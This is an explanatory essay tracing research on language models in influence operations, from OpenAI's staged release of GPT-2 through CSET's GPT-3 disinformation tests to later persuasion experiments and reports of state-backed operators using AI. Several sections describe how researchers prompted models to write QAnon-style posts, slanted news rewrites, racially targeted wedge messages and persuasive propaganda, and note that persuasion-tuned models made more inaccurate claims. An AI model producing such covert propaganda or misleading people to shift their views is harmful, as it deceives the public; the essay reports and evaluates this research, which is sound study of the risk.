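# Early forecasts of language models in influence operations, from GPT-2 to the 2023 CSET-OpenAI-Stanford report

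## Why did OpenAI hold back GPT-2 in 2019, and what did the delay achieve?

A language model is an AI system that learns from a large body of text to predict the next piece of text. By predicting one word after another, it can also write. A person steers it with a prompt, which is text that gives the model instructions or an opening to continue. An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience, whether its messages are true or false. Disinformation is a narrower term that covers only false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose. Between 2019 and January 2023, researchers warned in three pieces of work that language models could supply influence operations with cheap text in bulk: OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, tests of the larger GPT-3 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and a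 joint report by researchers at CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory.

The best-known influence operation at the time was run by the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans online around the 2016 US election. The IRA paid people to write, which meant that more posts required more wages and that the writers had to pass as natives of another country. A machine that wrote fluent English on any subject might ease both constraints, so people who worried about propaganda had reason to ask whether the writing could be automated.

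### What OpenAI announced and what it withheld

OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, introduced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numerical values a model adjusts as it learns), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI trained the model on text from 8 million web pages, which it collected by following links that Reddit users had shared and voted up.

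On familiar subjects such as Brexit, GPT-2 produced a reasonable sample about half the time. On technical subjects it could do badly, and it sometimes repeated itself, changed topic abruptly or described impossible events such as fires burning under water. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples, gave more control over the output. After fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, OpenAI could use it to generate reviews with a chosen star rating and product category.

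OpenAI named four possible misuses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing. It therefore published only a much smaller version of GPT-2 and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, but said that withholding the model would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

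In February, OpenAI said it would discuss its strategy again in six months, but it did not promise to release the rest. According to MIT Technology Review, it did not change its position until May, when it adopted a "staged release", under which it would publish increasingly large versions and study the risks between steps.

| 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Announced GPT-2 and withheld the three larger versions |
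| May | 355 million | Published sample texts from all four versions and offered the two largest to research partners |
| August | 774 million | Published a first report on the release and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published an updated report and a detector for GPT-2's text |

(OpenAI's first posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. They are the same models.)

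### Who might misuse it, and who was trying

In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) described what OpenAI and its partners had learned by November. They sorted potential abusers into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier consisted of ideologues and curious people with little skill or money. The middle tier consisted of people who could program well enough to build a harmful product, such as a web spam tool. The top tier consisted of "advanced persistent threats", a security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, including some that work for states.

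OpenAI could watch the lower two tiers. It monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements, because it expected public discussion to give early warning of private work. It found people discussing misuse and a few explicit public plans, but no clear evidence that anyone was sharing malicious code, and no large-scale misuse. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to February's press coverage. It had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little understanding of machine learning. By November, some forum users thought GPT-2 could be used for spam and phishing, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had started writing the code.

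Solaiman and colleagues thought that states, their top tier of threat actors, were the most likely to have both the means and the motive for misuse. They conceded that OpenAI could not observe such groups well or devote significant resources to fighting them. They also mentioned, without elaborating, that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

### What the partners and the detector tests found

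Four research partners studied the models under agreements with OpenAI. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning. The other two, Cornell University and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, had results ready for the November report.

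The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist. They prompted each version with the same opening, "The greatest danger facing the world today is". Keyword counts and topic clustering showed that each version's output used the vocabulary of its sources, although the white supremacist output at one point drifted into an attack on Christianity. Fine-tuning could therefore make GPT-2 produce text resembling extremist writing, but the researchers did not yet know whether readers would take it for the work of a real extremist. They had planned a survey to find out but had not yet run it.

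Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the group Politiwatch tested whether readers found GPT-2's news stories credible, in work that later led to a journal paper with OpenAI's Miles Brundage. In their earlier test, a person chose the most readable of GPT-2's attempts to continue a New York Times article. Readers judged stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 per cent of the time. They judged stories from the two larger versions credible around 75 per cent of the time, which was statistically similar to the result for real Times articles.

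Hand-picking stories makes a model look better than it is, and it takes labour that a propagandist would hope to save. The follow-up study used stories that had not been hand-picked. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of three versions of GPT-2, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a script removed stray advertisements. Two hundred people per version each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the three ratings into a credibility score out of 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model, and the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Some readers suspected "fake news", and one complained that the story had the United States and North Korea fighting two nuclear wars,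 but none said they thought a machine had written the story they read.

OpenAI cited these scores when it released the full model, reasoning that if the last increase in size added so little credibility, it also added little risk. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. The models generated all the stories from a single news item, and Kreps and McCain tested the versions one after another, so the groups of readers may have differed. A credibility score also measures only whether people believe a text, while an influence operation aims to change their opinions.

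Software might catch machine-written text that readers missed, so OpenAI built a detector by training RoBERTa, an existing language model suited to classifying text, to tell GPT-2's writing from ordinary web pages. It identified the full model's output with about 95 per cent accuracy. Accuracy passed 90 per cent only when texts reached about 70 English words, and many social media posts are shorter than that. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on a new style could also make detection less accurate if the detector had not been trained on that style. In another of OpenAI's tests, accuracy fell to 76 per cent after GPT-2 was fine-tuned on Amazon reviews.

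Even a detector that is 95 per cent accurate would raise mostly false alarms if machines wrote only a small share of posts. If a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 posts, and the detector erred equally often on both kinds, it would catch 95 of the machine's posts and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so about five flags in six would be false. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate. Solaiman and colleagues expected platforms to keep relying on metadata, such as how many accounts share an internet address or how fast an account writes, because these signals do not depend on the quality of the prose.

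They also gave a warning that has held up well. In 2019, language models still couldn't consistently produce convincing messages without human supervision. They argued that this difficulty gave someone an incentive to build a public interface for producing synthetic text at scale, and that an easy interface could let people with no skill misuse the technology. They called this "a substantial threat but hard to predict exactly when it might occur", and compared it to the app that let amateurs make deepfakes. A website called Talk to Transformer already let anyone try the smaller versions of GPT-2. In June 2020, seven months after the warning, OpenAI itself began giving developers access to its models through its own servers, where it could monitor users and cut them off. It opened such a service to the general public with ChatGPT in late 2022.

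### The case against withholding

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated the cost of copying the model. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), he calculated that 80 rented graphics processors could train it in a month for about $50,000, and doubled the figure to allow for trial and error. A foreign power that wanted to sway an election could easily find $100,000, but small organisations could not. Since Howard saw no practical defence except to use the same models to identify and answer disinformation, withholding GPT-2 risked leaving small organisations without a defence while a foreign power could still build its own copy.

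Howard nonetheless saw value in a delay. Security researchers who find a flaw are expected to warn people before they publish the details, and Howard did not want AI to adopt a laxer norm. Howard said "Frankly, I don't know" when asked whether OpenAI should release the model.

In OpenAI's reply to the argument from defence, Solaiman and colleagues agreed that defenders benefit from access, but wrote that "releasing models enables misuse itself and defenses are not impenetrable". OpenAI tried to help defenders without full publication. In May it published about 250,000 sample texts for each version and setting, enough to train a detector, and it shared the larger versions with its partners. This only partly answered Howard's objection. Each partnership took long negotiation, there were only four partners, and Solaiman and colleagues listed fairness to researchers without much computing power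 among the problems still to solve.

Much of the academic reaction was harsher. By Howard's account, most researchers in the field thought that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had held it back to generate hype. There was a serious argument behind the mockery. GPT-2 was largely a bigger version of a known design, many groups were already doing similar work, and any of dozens of good laboratories might match it within months. If so, withholding one copy protected nobody, and the announcement mainly advertised the model. It did not help OpenAI's case that it had given a few news outlets a demonstration version (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

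OpenAI had conceded in advance that others could build such a model, and claimed only to be buying time. Howard defended OpenAI against the charge that GPT-2 was not novel, arguing that showing what is possible often matters more than inventing a new method, and that people had ignored years of warnings until they saw the output. It is harder to settle whether OpenAI held the model back for publicity, because publicity helped both the company and the debate about publication norms that OpenAI said it wanted to start.

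### Two student copies

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, soon tested the claim that others could copy GPT-2. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, from June 2019, describes the attempt, which took about 200 hours of work, 600 to 800 euros and a large amount of free computing from Google. Leahy planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to, but kept it private after talking with other researchers. The copy also turned out to be poor. According to Leahy's *Addendum*, it scored 109.47 on a standard test of prediction, where lower is better, while GPT-2 scored 8.63. Leahy doubted that the copy wrote even as well as the smallest version of GPT-2, which was already public.

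The second attempt came closer. In August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling had trained a model the size of GPT-2 with about $50,000 worth of computing. It performed similarly to GPT-2 on most tests, and they put it online. Their reasoning was close to Howard's. They argued that many interested parties could do the same, and that models of this kind were the best way to detect machine-written text.

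When OpenAI published its 774-million version in August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had yet released a full-size copy. The Brown model appeared shortly afterwards. Judging by these dates, withholding GPT-2 kept a full-size version off the open internet for about six months, somewhat longer than the "couple of months" that Howard had thought the likely minimum. Waiting until November did not extend that period, because the Brown model was already public. OpenAI said it finished the process for a different reason, to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

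OpenAI's example had some influence on other developers. Hugging Face, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, took similar approaches with their own models. But coordination was poor. Solaiman and colleagues complained that they mostly could not find out how other groups' replications were going, and the Brown students reported that they had tried several times to get technical details from GPT-2's creators and failed.

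### Why nine quiet months prove little

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The Decoder wrote in 2026 that the feared harms never materialised, but OpenAI's monitoring could not have established that, or shown whether the caution had worked. It covered public forums, where the least capable people talk. A state agency that used GPT-2 to draft posts would have had no reason to discuss it there, and the Cornell readers had shown how easily such posts might pass for human work.

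Even better monitoring could not have shown whether the delay prevented misuse. For most of those nine months the public had only the smaller versions, so a lack of misuse was weak evidence of what people would have done with the full model. The delay may have deterred someone, GPT-2 may have been too erratic to be worth a propagandist's time, or paid writers may already have been cheap enough. Any of these would explain the lack of misuse. Choosing between them would require a comparison, such as a similar model released without delay and monitored just as closely.

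The finding does support Solaiman and colleagues' own narrower conclusion that the threat from unskilled users was less immediate than OpenAI had supposed in February. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the February announcement, returned to the question of timing five years later. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024) in *GPT-2 five years later*, he compares the problem to financial trading, where a person may be right about what will happen and still have little chance of saying when. Willison noted that by then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for around $20.

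### What became of staged release

In early 2025 OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave a different account of how the company had handled GPT-2. It said that OpenAI had then expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden leap, and so treated existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". The company now favours "iterative deployment", in which it releases a system, sees how people use and abuse it, and improves the safeguards on the next one. Brundage, who had helped to plan the GPT-2 release and had since left OpenAI, objected that the expectation of a sudden leap had nothing to do with it, and that the release had foreshadowed iterative deployment, since OpenAI published the model in steps and shared lessons at each one.

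The record from 2019 mostly supports Brundage. In February OpenAI cited fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam, all ordinary misuses of GPT-2 itself. But the plan to release the model in steps dates only from May, so the first decision was closer to simply withholding it than Brundage's account suggests. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raised a separate doubt about the newer policy in an interview with Nolan. He said that learning from each release works best when releases are frequent and the changes small, but that a new system may differ a great deal from the last.

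For GPT-2, "staged release" meant publishing the weights (the trained parameters) of weaker versions before those of the strongest. The online essay *Staged release* observes that the term has grown vaguer since. In the most prominent recent case, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, limited who could use a model and how. It at first deemed its Mythos model too dangerous to release, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. From April 2026 it gave a preview to a strictly limited group. In June it launched Claude Mythos 5 together with Claude Fable 5, a version for general use with restrictions on what users can do. The danger this time was to computer security, because Mythos 5 could break into software that people had believed secure, as *Behold Mythos!* reported.

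Marcus revived the old accusation in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. He recalled the GPT-2 announcement and accused Anthropic of manipulating the media in the same way, by calling a model too dangerous to release, then adding some guardrails and selling it to anyone who could pay.

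## How well could GPT-3 write disinformation when CSET tested it?

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020. It was more than 100 times the size of the largest GPT-2, but its main attraction for a propagandist was that it was easier to steer. Users generally had to fine-tune GPT-2 to make it write in a particular style. With GPT-3, they could put a few examples in the prompt and the model would imitate them, a technique called few-shot prompting. OpenAI did not publish the weights this time, and let people use the model only through its own servers, which is known as API access.

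*The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) describes tests that a Middlebury centre ran on GPT-3 through OpenAI's programme for academics. In 2019 the centre had spent 10 to 12 hours training GPT-2 on the manifestos of white supremacist killers, after which the model wrote everything in the tone of a manifesto. GPT-3 could produce extremist text from a prompt alone. When the researchers asked it plainly about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory built on the cryptic posts of a supposed government insider called Q, it gave neutral answers, including that there was no evidence that Q was a military intelligence official. When they put three question-and-answer pairs written from a believer's point of view before the same questions, GPT-3 answered as a believer would and called Q a high-level insider. It could also continue a neo-Nazi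 forum thread in several voices and write Russian text from English instructions.

McGuffie and Newhouse took each example from their first or second attempt at a prompt to avoid picking flattering ones. Their view that such text would pass as genuine on extremist forums was based on their expertise, not on measured reader reactions. They thought OpenAI's safeguards were strong and worried more about copies of the model that had none.

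### The human-machine team and its six tasks

In May 2021 Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova of CSET published *Truth, Lies, and Automation*. They had spent about six months, with free access to GPT-3, testing how much of a disinformation campaign's writing it could do. They focused on what they called a human-machine team, in which a person writes the prompt, GPT-3 produces text, and the person selects or edits the results. They did not expect GPT-3 to work alone, and wrote that "No currently existing autonomous system could replace the entirety of the IRA" (quoted in Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI*, 2021).

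The simplest of CSET's six tasks was narrative reiteration, or writing many short messages on one theme. In a test on climate change denial, the researchers gave GPT-3 a set of tweets and it wrote new ones to match, according to an article on CSET's website. CSET judged in its summary of the report that GPT-3 excelled at this task with little human involvement. Tweets are short enough for a model to stay coherent, and this kind of campaign needs variety more than argument.

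Longer texts were a harder test because GPT-3 tended to lack focus. In a task called narrative elaboration, CSET gave the model as little as a headline and had it write a medium-length story that fitted a chosen worldview. CSET rated its performance as good and found that fine-tuning made it consistent.

Narrative manipulation meant rewriting a news article to give it a different slant. Lohn and Musser showed an example in *Disinformation at Scale*, their talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2021, in which GPT-3 rewrote an Associated Press report on the storming of the US Capitol. The original headline said that Donald Trump had not asked supporters to disperse. GPT-3's headline described Trump as rightfully disappointed, and its text portrayed him as saddened by the chaos and wanting peaceful protest. The events were the same, but a reader would probably form the opposite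 view of Trump. CSET thought that GPT-3 did narrative manipulation reasonably well with little oversight, but cautioned that the test was small.

Narrative seeding means inventing stories that could become the basis of a conspiracy theory. Lohn and Musser's slides show that the researchers imitated QAnon. They wrote a one-sentence instruction telling GPT-3 to pose as a government insider who helps readers find the truth without directly revealing secrets. Below it they placed numbered examples in Q's style, made up of leading questions and sentence fragments. GPT-3 then wrote the next post in the series, which consisted mostly of questions about travel and foreign donations, followed by a few names and ominous single words. The post hinted at a crime without alleging anything a reader could check. The operator then only had to choose which posts to keep, and Q's style makes that easy because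 readers expect the posts to be obscure and supply the missing story themselves.

Vice reported that the researchers did not test these posts on the public for ethical reasons. They found that GPT-3 easily mimicked Q, but without such a test they could not say how potential followers would respond. They suggested that quantity might make up for weak material, since a campaign that spreads many narratives is more likely to have one go viral.

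Narrative wedging targets members of a particular group, often defined by race or religion, to prompt them to act or to deepen a division. CSET found that a human-machine team could write credible messages of this kind in minutes. GPT-3 used stereotypes and racist language in these messages, which CSET called a particular concern. CSET pointed out that the model's faults, including its tendency to adopt extreme views, mattered less in disinformation than in most products.

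### The survey on Afghanistan and China

For the first five tasks, CSET rated only the quality of the writing. For the sixth, narrative persuasion, the researchers also surveyed an audience. GPT-3 wrote short messages for and against two U.S. foreign policy proposals, withdrawing troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China.

In Lohn and Musser's examples, the case for withdrawal was that the war had put the country in debt and taken the lives of a generation of Afghan children, while the case against was that the United States still had an interest in a stable Afghanistan. One message supporting sanctions said that China had hacked the government's computers, and one opposing them warned that they would make it harder to cooperate on climate change. The message about hacking also urged readers not to let President Trump repeat Barack Obama's mistake. Trump had left office by the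 time the report came out, which illustrates CSET's remark that GPT-3's training data limited what it could write.

*AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input* (Dunhill, 2021) reports that CSET surveyed 1,171 Americans, asking for their opinions, showing them messages, and then asking how convincing the messages were and whether they had changed the respondents' minds. Respondents found the messages at least somewhat convincing 63 per cent of the time, whatever their own position, and 70 per cent of the time when they already agreed. On one issue, people who had seen the messages were 54 per cent more likely to agree with the position the messages took. The result that drew most attention was that the share of people who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and the researchers had selected.

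The doubling and the 54 per cent are both ratios, which can make a small change look large. A rise from 5 to 10 per cent, for example, is also a doubling. Respondents gave their opinions soon after reading, so the survey could not show whether the change lasted. They were also given the messages to read, whereas people on social media can scroll past a post or see someone contradict it. And because people had picked the messages, the result measures the human-machine team, not GPT-3 alone.

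The need for human selection was central to the criticism in The Next Web's *GPT-3's ability to 'write disinformation' is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021). The Next Web praised the research but objected to headlines about a machine that could dupe people. It argued that GPT-3 was about as likely to produce gibberish as sense, that its tweets needed heavy curation, and that its articles were "pretty much useless" for deceiving anyone. It added that troll farms already knew which lies worked and had staff who could write them more cheaply. The criticism of the headlines was fair, but CSET had treated the human editor as central from the start. CSET also judged that GPT-3 did well at elaboration and reasonably well at manipulation, which contradicts the claim about articles that later experiments tested directly.

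### What CSET concluded

CSET expected GPT-3 to help propagandists write messages of moderate to high quality on a much greater scale, but not to replace all of them. It called its results a low-end estimate, because an adversary with more resources, more technical skill and no ethical constraints could probably do better. Global Government Forum's *AI could scale up disinformation campaigns, researchers warn* (2021) reports that the researchers thought such an adversary would need the model, capable operators, and the computing power and technical capacity to run it. GPT-3 itself was not publicly available, but CSET believed that foreign governments, especially those of China and Russia, could deploy something like it. It thought that training and running such a system would be harder for them, though almost certainly possible. CSET did not assume that they would choose to, and it called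 a flood of automated propaganda plausible but not inevitable.

GPT-3's text resembled human writing and came with no metadata to identify its origin, so CSET saw little use in trying to establish who or what had written a post. A campaign also needs fake accounts to distribute its messages, and GPT-3 did not provide those, so CSET recommended that defenders look for the accounts.

### Propaganda by GPT-3 against propaganda by people

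In December 2021, researchers at Stanford and CSET compared GPT-3's writing with real propaganda, which CSET's survey had not done. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports that study, which used a larger sample and longer texts than the survey. The researchers started with six articles of 151 to 308 words that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing the article's main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic, 18 in all.

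The researchers then reduced each original article to a one-sentence thesis, such as the false claim that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US border with Mexico. They asked 8,221 American adults how much they agreed with these statements. Each person rated four of the six statements without reading anything on the subject, and the other two after reading an article on each. Respondents did not learn that the articles came from propaganda sources until the survey was over.

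| What respondents had read | Share who agreed with the thesis |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from prompts that a fluent English speaker had improved | 46.4% |
| The best of three articles on each topic, from improved prompts | 52.7% |

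Without any selection, GPT-3's articles were slightly less persuasive than the propagandists'. After a person discarded the two that did not make the intended claim, the difference was no longer statistically significant. This supports CSET's idea of a human-machine team and shows how little the human had to do. It also answers The Next Web's charge about articles, since 16 of 18 made the intended point. The last figure in the table is less reliable because Goldstein and colleagues identified the best articles by how much respondents agreed with the claims after reading them, which a propagandist could know only by testing the articles on readers first.

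The rise from 24.4 to 43.5 per cent is close to the doubling that CSET reported, but the two surveys measured different things. Most of Goldstein's statements were factual claims about obscure matters on which few Americans would have had a firm view. A reader may accept an article's claim that something happened without changing any political opinion. Opinions about sanctions are probably harder to change. Only 38.7 per cent of readers found the real propaganda trustworthy, so it was also a modest standard to match, as Goldstein and colleagues acknowledged.

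*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reviews an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people judged whether tweets were true or false, and whether a person or GPT-3 had written them. Participants could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those written by people. They were slightly better at recognising false tweets by people, with a score of 0.92 against 0.89 for GPT-3's. The difference was statistically significant, but it is too small to make GPT-3 notably better than the average Twitter user at writing convincing false tweets.

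These researchers all generated the text themselves. *Generative propaganda*, from Clemson University, instead reports a survey experiment on articles from DC Weekly, a propaganda site that had begun using AI tools. The Clemson researchers compared readers' responses to articles from before and after the change, using only articles on Russia's invasion of Ukraine to keep the subject constant. *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the site increased its output and that readers found the newer articles no less credible or persuasive. This is close to CSET's prediction that a human-machine team would produce more text of similar quality.

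### From messages to conversations

GPT-3 is long out of date, and later experiments have tested models that argue with people in real time. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could have left after two exchanges and still been paid.

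Some participants instead read a single 200-word message, the condition closest to CSET's survey. Conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, moved opinion 2.94 points further than a message by the same model, or 41 per cent more. The message alone therefore moved opinion by about 7 points out of 100, which confirms that a short text by a language model can shift political opinions, though 7 points sounds much less dramatic than a doubling. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the effect lasted, which CSET had not done. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

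By 2026, researchers were comparing AI with skilled persuaders rather than anonymous propagandists. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than the experts in written conversation. An influence operation would still have to get its targets into a conversation, and most posts by fake accounts don't start one.

CSET assumed that the editor in its human-machine team would choose the best output, a job that software can now partly do. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how much a given reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o from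 August 2024. The leading commercial models gained much less, 0.63 points on average.

Tailoring messages to individuals, which CSET had included in its persuasion task, mattered less than many people had feared. Giving the models information about a participant's views or background added only 0.43 points on average. The most effective of eight strategies was telling the model to supply facts and evidence, which produced a shift of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But many of those facts were unreliable. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Buchanan and CSET's other authors had suspected something similar of systems like GPT-3, which they thought "more adept as fabulists than as staid truth-tellers".

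## What did the 2023 report expect to change, and has it happened?

CSET's tests showed what GPT-3 could write, but not who would use such a model or how it would change their campaigns. To work on those questions, CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online platforms, held a two-day workshop in October 2021 for 30 experts on AI, disinformation and policy. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) developed the workshop's white paper into *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, which came out in January, about six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

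The 2023 report did not claim to speak for everyone at the workshop, and it warned that several of its authors worked for AI developers, which might bias their view. It expressed "high confidence" that language models would be useful for influence operations, but said it was unclear exactly how. It called its projections about the technology plausible futures for the medium term, "not intended as explicit forecasts". It gave no dates or probabilities, so later evidence can show only whether events moved in the direction it described.

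### Seven changes to actors, behaviour and content

Goldstein and colleagues organised their expectations with the ABC framework, which the disinformation researcher Camille François published in 2019. It divides a campaign into actors (who is behind it), behaviour (the techniques they use) and content (what they spread). The division is useful because a campaign can be deceptive in one part and genuine in another. Real activists, for instance, may use fake accounts to promote a true story.

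| Part | Expected change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | More propagandists, of more kinds | Cheaper text makes campaigns attractive to more people |
| Actors | A bigger role for firms that sell propaganda | Firms that automate their writing gain an advantage |
| Behaviour | Larger campaigns | Automated writing is easier to scale up |
| Behaviour | Cheaper versions of existing tactics | Operators can, for example, test more messages on one platform before using them on others |
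| Behaviour | New tactics | Chatbots could talk to targets one to one |
| Content | More credible and persuasive messages | Models can make up for a writer's weak grasp of the target's language or culture |
| Content | Propaganda that is harder to discover | Models can reword a message, while many campaigns give themselves away by pasting the same text |

They already had some evidence that people with few resources could do this. In 2022 a researcher fine-tuned a freely available model on posts from the anonymous forum 4chan, named it GPT-4chan, and used it to post more than 30,000 messages there in three days. In October 2019, when Idaho asked for public comments on a proposed change to Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, a Harvard medical student submitted comments that GPT-2 had written as if they came from ordinary citizens. Volunteers later could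 not tell them from comments by people. Sarah Kreps, who had tested GPT-2's news stories for OpenAI, and Doug Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often on some topics, and on others there was no detectable difference.

None of these people was running a propaganda campaign or had to find an audience. Anyone can post on 4chan, and Idaho's officials and the legislators were expecting to hear from the public. The three cases show that a person with little money can produce the text, which is only part of what an influence operation needs.

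For longer texts, Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to remove the need for plagiarism and hired writers, which had caused earlier fronts to fail. Russian military intelligence ran a website called the Inside Syria Media Center, whose invented journalists placed articles in real publications. The scheme failed after those journalists began to plagiarise each other and an editor asked about it. People linked to the IRA then hired real freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for, and some of them exposed the operation when they looked into their employer.

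### The unknowns, and the arrival of ChatGPT

Goldstein and colleagues listed five "critical unknowns" that would determine how far propagandists adopted language models. They asked whether general research would produce new abilities useful for influence, such as persuasion in long conversations, and whether propagandists would do better with models built for the purpose than with general ones. They also asked how much different actors would invest, whether governments or industries would come to treat automated propaganda as unacceptable, and when easy tools for generating text would become public.

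Goldstein and colleagues thought that an easy-to-use tool for generating text could bring in propagandists who knew nothing about machine learning, and could tempt firms and individuals who had never run a campaign. Their concern came from what had happened with profile pictures. Making a realistic fake face once required running a model on your own computer. After websites began offering such faces to anyone, the faces became common in influence operations.

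The 2023 report stated that, in 2022, no free online tool could produce text of the best available quality at scale. ChatGPT had largely made that out of date by the time the report came out, since it was free and accepted requests in ordinary language. However, the report was concerned about "unregulated" tools, and OpenAI could see what ChatGPT's users typed and ban them. Open-weight models offer a way around such oversight. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that a Chinese programme of "cyber special operations" emphasises Chinese open-weight models running on the operators' own machines.

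### When a model is cheaper than a writer

Most of the seven changes depend on cheaper writing, and Goldstein and colleagues calculated when a model would save money for an operation that pays its staff an hourly wage *w*. In an hour, a person can write *L_h* posts or review *L_r* posts written by a model. Generating one post costs *c*, and a share *p* of the model's posts are good enough to use.

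A post written by hand costs *w/L_h*. To get one usable post from the model, the operator has to generate and review 1/*p* posts on average, because some will be rejects. Each of these costs *c* to generate and *w/L_r* to review, so a usable post costs (*c* + *w/L_r*)/*p*. The model is cheaper when

(*c* + *w/L_r*)/*p* < *w/L_h*

If the operator uses a public model, or trains one and reuses it for many campaigns, *c* falls towards the cost of electricity and can be ignored. The wage then cancels out, which leaves

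*L_r/L_h* > 1/*p*

For example, a person paid $20 an hour might write 10 posts or review 100 in that time. Each post the person writes costs $2.00, and each review costs $0.20. If a quarter of the model's posts are usable, the person reviews four on average to find a usable one, which costs $0.80. The two methods cost the same when a tenth of the model's posts are usable.

The Next Web criticised CSET on the grounds that troll farms already had people who could write lies more cheaply. The result also partly answers that criticism, because the wage cancels out. Low wages make writing and reviewing cheaper in the same proportion, so they favour human writers only when generating the text costs a significant amount.

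Micah Musser, who co-wrote the report, developed the calculation in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). Musser estimated that a model would start to save money when roughly 25 per cent of its output was usable, and that a very reliable one could cut the cost of content by up to 70 per cent. In the simple formula, the 25 per cent threshold assumes that a person reviews posts only four times as fast as they write them. Musser also concluded that even a state running many large operations a year would probably not save money by training its own model for them. The operators OpenAI later caught were using its general-purpose models.

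The calculation covers only writing. An operation also needs accounts that survive a platform's checks, ways to distribute its messages and an audience that pays attention. If writing makes up a fifth of its budget, a 60 per cent saving on writing reduces the total by only 12 per cent. A post also counts as usable if the reviewer accepts it, whether or not anyone reads it.

### What operators did with the models

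OpenAI measures how far operations spread with the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020 before joining the company. A Category 1 operation stays on one platform and does not spread beyond its own accounts. A Category 2 operation either appears on several platforms without spreading or spreads on just one, and a Category 3 operation spreads on several. In Category 4, the mainstream media pick up the story, and in Category 5, prominent people do. A Category 6 operation provokes a policy response, violence or some other concrete action. The scale measures reach, so a high rating does not show that anyone changed their mind.

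OpenAI's first report on covert operations, in May 2024, described five, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. The operations used OpenAI's models mainly to write social media posts and comments, and none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates impact, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The 2023 report's confident prediction that propagandists would find language models useful had therefore come true within 16 months, at least in the sense that they were using them.

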